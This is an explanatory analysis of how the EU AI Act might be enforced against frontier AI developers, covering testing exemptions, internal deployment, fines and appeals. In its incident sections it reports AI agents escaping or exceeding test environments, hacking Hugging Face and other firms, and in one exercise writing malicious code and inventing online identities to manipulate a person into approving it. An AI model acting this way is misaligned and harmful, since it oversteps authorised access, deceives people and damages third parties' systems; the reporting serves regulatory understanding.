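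ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wants to use its access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in European software, whereas an AI Office evaluation under the AI Act would check whether Anthropic's safeguards and security meet the Act's requirements. In May, the Commission said it would make sure it got access after August "if needed". There is no public sign that it used its new powers to do so, and its spokesman attributed ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration".

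CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the AI Office needed to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' claims. It described the EU as "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure. The August powers help, because a company they cover can no longer lawfully refuse a valid request. But these powers do not bind the US government, which could cut off European testers again, and fining the company would not restore their access.

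Some of the delay was more practical, because Europe needed a secure way to use the model. Techzine reports that the Commission planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026, developed with the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. If the platform works, the next negotiation should not have to settle how to use a model securely.

### What can insiders and customers add?

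An AI provider's employees may know whether its answers are false. At the end of November 2025, the Commission opened a whistleblower tool for them and for others with a professional connection to a provider, such as contractors and shareholders. They can write anonymously and in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

The AI Office has two other channels, which the European Commission also describes as confidential. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can report suspected breaches by its provider. Any person or company can use a separate complaint tool, but only about AI systems that the Office supervises. A member of the public who thinks a laboratory has poor security for its model therefore has no dedicated form for reporting it.

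Suppose a laboratory tells the Office that an outside firm tested its security, and an engineer reports that the firm never looked at the servers holding the weights. The Office could then ask for the firm's contract and full report, which it might never have thought to request without the tip. With those documents, two officials could probably settle the matter in an afternoon.

A tip is only a lead, though, because the engineer might be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an anonymous engineer may be difficult to question. Insiders may keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs or own shares in the company, so the Office cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that a company's answers are true.

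### Is the Office too small?

Many people close to the AI Act think the AI Office has too few staff. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, nearly three times the number they had in summer 2026. Officials in the office have also described it as understaffed, according to a Politico report cited by LaCasse. They have an interest in a bigger budget, but the slow recruitment and long vacancies support their complaint.

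The case for a small office is that it does not need to check everything. Lawfare argued in May that asking all signatories of the Code of Practice how they were meeting their commitments would establish a baseline and expose gaps early. Comparing the answers takes little work. If four laboratories limit how much data can leave their servers and a fifth says this is impossible, officials know whom to question next. Mätzler, whose firm represents the companies receiving the requests, writes that the Office had "done its homework" before sending the first ones.

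Spot checks can also be effective. Suppose a company makes 50 factual statements, five of them false, and the Office checks ten at random thoroughly enough to expose any falsehood. It has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the false statements. A company that lies often is therefore taking a considerable risk, especially as a single false answer can lead to a fine. But if only one statement is false, the chance of finding it falls to 20%, and that statement could concern something as important as who can copy the weights.

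Insiders are most useful for catching that kind of lie, since somebody at the company usually knows about it. They are much less useful when the company is wrong about its own model. If a laboratory sincerely believes its model cannot help someone make a weapon, there may be no whistleblower or document to contradict it. The Office would have to find the mistake by testing the model, which requires more experts than it had in August.

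## Does the Act cover AI models that cause harm while still being tested?

The AI Act does not regulate most testing done before a developer releases a model. No court has decided whether the Act applies when a model gets out of a test and breaks into someone else's systems. The Commission believes it can, but some of its arguments are much better than others. The most promising is that developers must assess and reduce risks while they are still developing a model. This argument is most convincing if the model was already on sale.

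### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI later found that the incident had affected more organisations than it had first reported. The models had also reached customers' environments on other companies' AI infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

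Anthropic followed on 30 July. Some of its Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI disclosed in August that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured a test and so let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* compares this to Anthropic's disclosure of the week before. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's models did not have to break out because someone had left them connected, though news reports often describe both cases as escapes.

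Britain's AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. It had run a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of those runs, the agents took 19 actions the institute had not authorised, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. In the worst case, Anthropic's agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. The agents had not escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

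Around the start of September, another incident involving OpenAI's models came to light, this time affecting a German website, according to MLex (2026).

### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Testing in real-world conditions is still covered. The exemption is meant to let a company find out that a model is dangerous before it has met all the rules for selling it.

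On the stricter reading, nothing that happens in a test before release can break the Act. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped.

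The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either for first use or for the company's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply an agent to Hugging Face, and it did not intend the agent to break in.

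Under the wider reading of the Act, a test loses its exemption once it reaches real people's systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

A hypothetical case with dates helps to separate the arguments. A laboratory finishes training a model in January. In March, engineers in its Dublin office start using it to write code. In April, the model escapes from a test and hacks a company in France. The laboratory releases the model to the public in June.

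| Argument | When would the model's developer come under the Act? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only release counts | June | Leaves the April break-in outside the Act |
| An escape that affects the EU market counts | April | The laboratory did not supply the model to anyone |
| Internal use counts | March | "Market" is an odd word for a company's own office |
| Developers must assess risks during development | June, but the Commission could then look back at April | The exemption may still protect the April test |

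### Does an escape count as real-world testing?

The exception for testing in real-world conditions is a weak basis for applying the Act to an escape. It refers to trials under Article 60, such as the recruitment firm trying its tool on real applicants, and that article concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) discusses these trials as one of the Act's tools for experimentation, alongside regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under a regulator's supervision.

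All of this assumes that the company planned the trial. A company that tried and failed to keep its model in a closed environment was not running a real-world test in that sense. The exception would fit the British institute's exercise better, because the institute chose to let the agents use the internet, but a British government body's experiment is not an obvious target for the AI Office.

The Act covers a company that tries a hiring tool on 50 volunteers with their consent and a regulator's approval. It would be strange if the Act did not also cover a company whose test accidentally affected thousands of strangers. This is a good argument for the wider reading, and it could persuade EU courts, which consider a law's purpose as well as its wording.

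Even if that exemption did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken a duty. The duties at issue apply to providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. So an unreleased model could still fall outside the Act, whatever "real-world conditions" means.

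The Commission seems to rely on a broader idea, that the Act applies once a model in testing escapes and affects the EU market. An official told Euronews anonymously in October, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable after such an escape, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

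That is a sensible place to draw the line, because it would leave properly contained tests alone, but it is harder to find in the text. The Act's coverage depends on whether a company placed a model on the market, and a model can affect a market without being placed there. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to want such a rule, but a company facing a fine would reasonably ask where the Act contains it.

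The test would also apply differently to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. It is not clear whether any of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered were in the EU. If none were, the official's argument might not apply to Anthropic.

Uuk's "black hole" overstates the gap somewhat, because the exemption is only from the AI Act. Under Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, research and development should comply with applicable EU law in any event, and hacking and data protection laws still apply during testing. In California, a legal non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But such laws mostly deal with damage after it has happened, while the AI Act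 requires developers of the most advanced models to look for dangers beforehand. Uuk wants to keep that requirement.

### Can internal use put a model on the market?

In September, the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, such as testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market. The Commission planned to assess each incident separately.

The idea predates the incidents. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) covers the arguments on both sides and notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

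The Commission's best argument starts from Recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Turning a model into a system involves giving it the tools, data and permissions without which it can do little. So a laboratory whose engineers rely on an in-house coding agent has probably built the model into a system already. That could bring the model under the Act well before its release, since companies sometimes use a model themselves for months first. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

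The use must, however, have some connection to the EU, such as staff in Dublin or Paris using the agent or its output. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could rely on that exemption for a minor office tool, but much less easily for a model that had broken into a platform holding EU users' data. A recital can help a court interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them.

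The larger problem is that the two companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Pistillo thinks the Act probably covers internal deployment, but says it excludes research and testing before that deployment. If testing counted as market placement, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing, because nobody can test a model without using it. The Commission's argument therefore works only if the company was already using the same model for ordinary work when the test went wrong. The official's later promise not to enforce during testing suggests that the Commission sees this difficulty too.

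A company might try to avoid the question by relying on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly. The Act treats research aimed at products separately, and EU chemicals law draws a similar distinction, with lighter rules for experiments under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it. A model would not qualify if the company testing it hopes to sell it or use it to build the next product.

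Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, criticised the Commission's plan to decide case by case. "That is not enough for legal certainty," he told MLex. His objection is fair, because a laboratory planning a test next month cannot tell from the Commission's answer whether the Act will apply. Some case-by-case judgement is unavoidable, since the answer depends largely on who was using the model and where. But the Commission could publish the facts it considers decisive without waiting for the legislators.

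### Duties that begin before release

The Commission may have a better option than treating an escape or a test as a sale. Some duties for model providers already concern the development stage, according to a Commission question-and-answer paper cited by Lexis+. For example, the duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk can arise before the model is finished.

Article 55 is more important here because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's development as well as its sale or use. A model that leaves its test environment and hacks another company closely matches two risks on the European Commission's list, loss of control and cyber offence.

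Bloomberg's sources seem to have this route in mind. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be asking why a company that sells advanced models in the EU had not foreseen what its next model might do, and why its containment was inadequate, rather than punishing the test itself.

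OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that Article 2(8) still exempts the test itself, and that Article 55 applies only once that specific model is on the market. This argument is strong for a model that a company never releases, but weaker for one it does release, because the word "development" in Article 55 would have very little effect if the Commission could never examine how a company had developed a model.

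The answer therefore depends heavily on which models were involved. ThaiCERT names GPT-5.6 Sol and "an unreleased experimental model", which implies GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. MLex, however, describes the models that attacked Hugging Face simply as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it, and the Commission would have little need for its bolder arguments. It would still have to deal separately with the experimental model.

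Timing could also help the companies. Both made their main disclosures in July, just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Newer models were already subject to the duties, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for a failure that ended before it had the power to issue fines. The Commission might answer that poor risk assessment is a continuing failure, especially if it found the same weaknesses in August or September.

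### Is the Act too weak for frontier models?

Scannell also told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models, particularly on cybersecurity. He said the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, and that the most it can do is impose fines.

The Act's text contradicts Scannell on market access. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and McNeil also reports that Brussels can cut off access to the EU market. Scannell is closer to the truth about how that power would be enforced, because the Commission's main response to a company that refused to withdraw its model would be a fine. He is also right that a withdrawal may achieve little if people can still get the model online.

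The incidents expose a weakness that his criticism does not quite identify, which is that an order to take a model off the market has no effect on one that was never released. If an unreleased model is the danger, regulators need a say in how the laboratory contains and tests it, and the Act gives them that only indirectly, through the duty to manage risks.

Lagodinsky wants the law to cover models that cause harm during testing. He thinks the Act should be enough for frontier models, but that companies may need to reduce risks before a formal launch. In his view, the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when the public gets the model. He said legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption proved too broad for it to cover an escaped model. He describes the danger well, but he also concedes that the current text, which applies from the point a model reaches the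 market, might not cover it.

### From talks to possible investigations

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Its officials said that day that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, and that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", Foo reports.

Three days earlier, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, had complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. His account and the officials' could both be true if OpenAI told the Commission and nobody told the Parliament. The officials were better placed to know what the companies had sent them, but they also had an interest in appearing well informed.

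On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel more about the August requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was security, including whether laboratories run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. So the August letters probably covered the problem behind the summer's incidents, if only in general terms.

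The panel's experts also warned Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices, that many incidents might be going unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and asked for information about how they contain and test their models. According to Stanciuc, these requests went out in October. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU. These questions are much more specific than the August ones, so they were most likely sent in separate letters. The Commission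 would also need to know whether EU organisations were hit if it meant to argue that the escapes had affected the EU market.

Both companies replied. Either could have refused to answer by arguing that the Act does not cover testing, but it would have risked a fine for refusing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. Reuters carried the story the same day, and Cyprus News Agency published it in Greek as *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). However, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". By 6 December, it had not announced a formal case against either company.

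## What can happen after a company answers?

The European Commission can take no further action, ask more questions, or go as far as fining the company and telling it to take its model off the EU market. It does not have to take these steps in a fixed order. Under its implementing regulation, officials can question a company, test its model and request changes before they open formal proceedings.

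| Step | What the Commission needs first | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing | None |
| More questions | A need for information to assess compliance | Article 91 |
| Structured dialogue | Nothing | Articles 91 to 93 |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Article 92 |
| Formal proceedings | Conduct that could justify a fine | Article 101 and the implementing regulation |
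| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider of a model with systemic risk | Article 93 |
| Corrective measures | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Article 93 |
| Fine | Intent or negligence, and a chance for the company to reply | Article 101 |

### Silence, more questions and talks

A company may never find out that its answer satisfied the AI Office. The Commission must issue a closing decision only if it has opened formal proceedings, and a letter under Article 91 does not open them.

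A company can still be fined after a long silence. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. If a laboratory's security was inadequate until 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent it a new request in March 2028, the Commission could fine it until March 2033. Later requests could extend that deadline to September 2036.

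A company that gives a thin answer will most likely get more questions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in October. How many may depend on whether the company signed the Code of Practice. According to Lawfare, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, and tells other companies to expect more requests and to give more detail. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Meta has not signed and that X signed only the safety and security chapter.

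The AI Office prefers to start by talking. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, says the Office may use its formal powers where technical compliance dialogues "are not sufficient". The Office can also hold a structured dialogue before it requests a corrective measure. If talking does not establish whether a company's answer is true, the Office can evaluate the model.

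### Formal proceedings

When the Commission opens proceedings, it is considering a fine but has not yet found a breach. Before it can fine the company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be at most 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Companies can request an oral hearing in competition cases, but this regulation does not provide for one, so a company's defence depends heavily on its written reply.

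The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists or technical experts acting for the company can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they are not allowed to tell the company what they read.

This could make some accusations hard to answer. If the Commission argued that a laboratory's security was worse than its competitors', the laboratory's engineers would be best able to explain why the comparison was unfair. But they could not read the competitors' unredacted answers, so an outside expert would have to make the argument without discussing the details with them.

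Article 94 gives model providers further rights, borrowed from product safety law. They apply where the AI Act has no more specific rule, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. They include ten working days to respond, the same period that a national authority must normally give. A company could therefore have about two weeks to contest a demand to withdraw its model, but three weeks to contest a fine.

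If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them if the company gave it false or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Binding commitments

A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to end a case by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a provider whose model had escaped from a test might promise to disconnect its test machines from the internet and let an outside firm check them every three months. If the provider broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

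Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies offer remedies without the Commission finding that they broke the rules. The arrangement is quick and avoids a court case, which could appeal to both sides in a dispute over whether the Act covers testing. But it would leave that question unanswered for every other laboratory. Lawfare also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

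Commitments under Article 93 must address a systemic risk, so a company that has only failed to publish its training summary cannot rely on them and still has to publish the summary.

### Can the Commission take a model off the market?

The AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Commission cannot itself remove the model. Wilson Sonsini and the Commission both list this power.

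Scannell's contrary view, which he gave to MLex, probably comes from the word "request" in Article 93. The European Commission "may request" that a provider take these steps, and people can normally decline a request. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The recital on enforcement also says that providers' duties should be "enforceable" through such requests. A provider that would rather pay the fine could still leave its model on sale, and Article 93 doesn't let the Commission make internet providers block it.

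The conditions differ from measure to measure. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which include the copyright and documentation duties, without evaluating the model. To request measures that reduce a systemic risk, it must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal, the harshest measure, has no such condition of its own, though a court would expect it to be proportionate. So if the Commission wanted a laboratory to improve its containment, it would probably have to evaluate the model first, however bad the laboratory's written answers were.

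The implementing regulation appears to go further. In urgent cases, where the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary evidence of a breach, it can "order interim measures" before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A company would have a good argument against such an order, because an implementing regulation cannot create a new power and the AI Act has no article on interim measures for models. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, contains a similar power in the law itself. The Commission could reply that it is only setting out how to use Article 93 in an emergency, and no court has decided the point.

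The AI Office has stronger powers over a chatbot that runs on the company's own model, because the chatbot is an AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, lets the Office order corrective action and withdraw the system from the market. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. For model providers, Article 101 expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines, although it mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to set amounts. The stronger powers apply only to breaches of the rules on systems, so the Office could not use them just because a laboratory had protected its model's weights badly.

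### What if the weights are already public?

Withdrawing a model works much better if the company keeps it on its own servers, because it can then cut off European customers, as Anthropic cut off users worldwide when the US government restricted Mythos 5. A few people might get around the block by hiding their location, but most businesses would have to switch to another model.

If the company has published the weights for download, it can delete its own copy but not the thousands that other people may have made. Anyone with the files could keep running the model offline. A recall would achieve even less. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as a measure to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, and a developer cannot do any of these to a file on a stranger's computer.

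A withdrawal would still have some effect. The developer would have to stop offering the model in the EU, including through any cloud service it runs. Large companies would probably avoid building products on a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, and well-known hosting sites might remove it. But people who wanted the model for a cyberattack would be the least likely to stop using it.

The AI Omnibus addresses a similar difficulty in its recital on the ban on AI-generated sexual imagery, which says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider released its system, "such as open-source releases". The Commission's best chance to intervene on dangerous open models is before the weights are published, which is also when its power to do so is least certain.

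### How large could a fine be?

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
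| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The limit for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare. Relative to company size, the maximum is harshest for small companies. Article 99, which covers AI systems, gives small and medium-sized companies the lower of its two limits, but Article 101, which covers models, does not.

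Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a requested measure and denying access for an evaluation. Lawfare also gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request or refusing access to a model, but this is a mistake. Those figures come from Article 99 and apply to false information about AI systems.

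The fine could be far below the maximum. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The amount must be proportionate but large enough to deter. A laboratory that left its weights poorly protected for a year should expect a larger fine than one that sent a complete answer three days late, but the Act gives no formula, so nobody outside the Commission can say how much larger.

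Delay can raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company. In competition cases, the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, and Article 101 has similar wording. If a laboratory's turnover doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion while the Commission investigated, the maximum would rise from €600 million to €1.2 billion.

### Appeals to the EU courts

A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case would normally start in the General Court, the lower of its two courts, and the company would have about two months to bring it. Under Article 101, judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

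A company could probably also challenge a request to withdraw its model, since ignoring the request can lead to a fine. The judges could annul the request if it was unlawful, but Article 101 lets them revise only fines. An appeal does not automatically suspend a fine or a withdrawal request. To keep selling its model during the appeal, a company would have to ask the court for a temporary suspension and show that the matter was urgent.

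### How quickly did the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act?

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, because the Commission also enforces that law directly against large technology companies. The act's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, on 18 December that year. It later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, as Lawfare notes.

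The Commission issued the first fine on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it opened the case against X. It fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, gaps in its public advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It left the harder questions in the case, including X's handling of illegal content, for later.

The AI Office has so far kept a similar pace. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, that would be about four months after it gained its powers, much as with X. If that case also took two years, the first fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be long out of date.

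The AI Act could turn out differently for several reasons. According to Lawfare, the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff, as well as years of experience with competition law. The Digital Services Act also allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the limit for AI models. Outsiders could see much of the evidence against X on its website, whereas most of the evidence about how a laboratory contains its models is inside the laboratory. The legal dispute about testing would add further delay.

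The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act against generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act helps only when the harm involves a platform it covers, so it would not help with a model that broke out of a test and hacked another company.

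### Should the Commission act quickly?

In a letter before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. Lawfare argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

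The pace of AI development supports this view. A two-year case may end with an order to fix a model that nobody uses any more, while an early intervention could still change how a laboratory tests its next model.

The case for patience is that the AI Office has few staff and the law is untested. If the Office fined a company over an escaped model and the court ruled that the Act does not cover testing, other laboratories would know they could ignore the Office on testing. Companies may also volunteer more information in talks than in proceedings, where their lawyers check every sentence. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

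The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition in digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". That pressure might explain a delay but would not legally justify one, and companies would learn from a delay that lobbying Washington works.

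The Commission can open cases quickly and take longer to decide on fines, because it does not need proof of a breach to open a case. A company that ignored a request or never published the training summary for a recent model would be a safer choice for the first fine. Such a case would attract less attention than one about an escaped agent, but the Commission could prove it from its own correspondence or the company's website.
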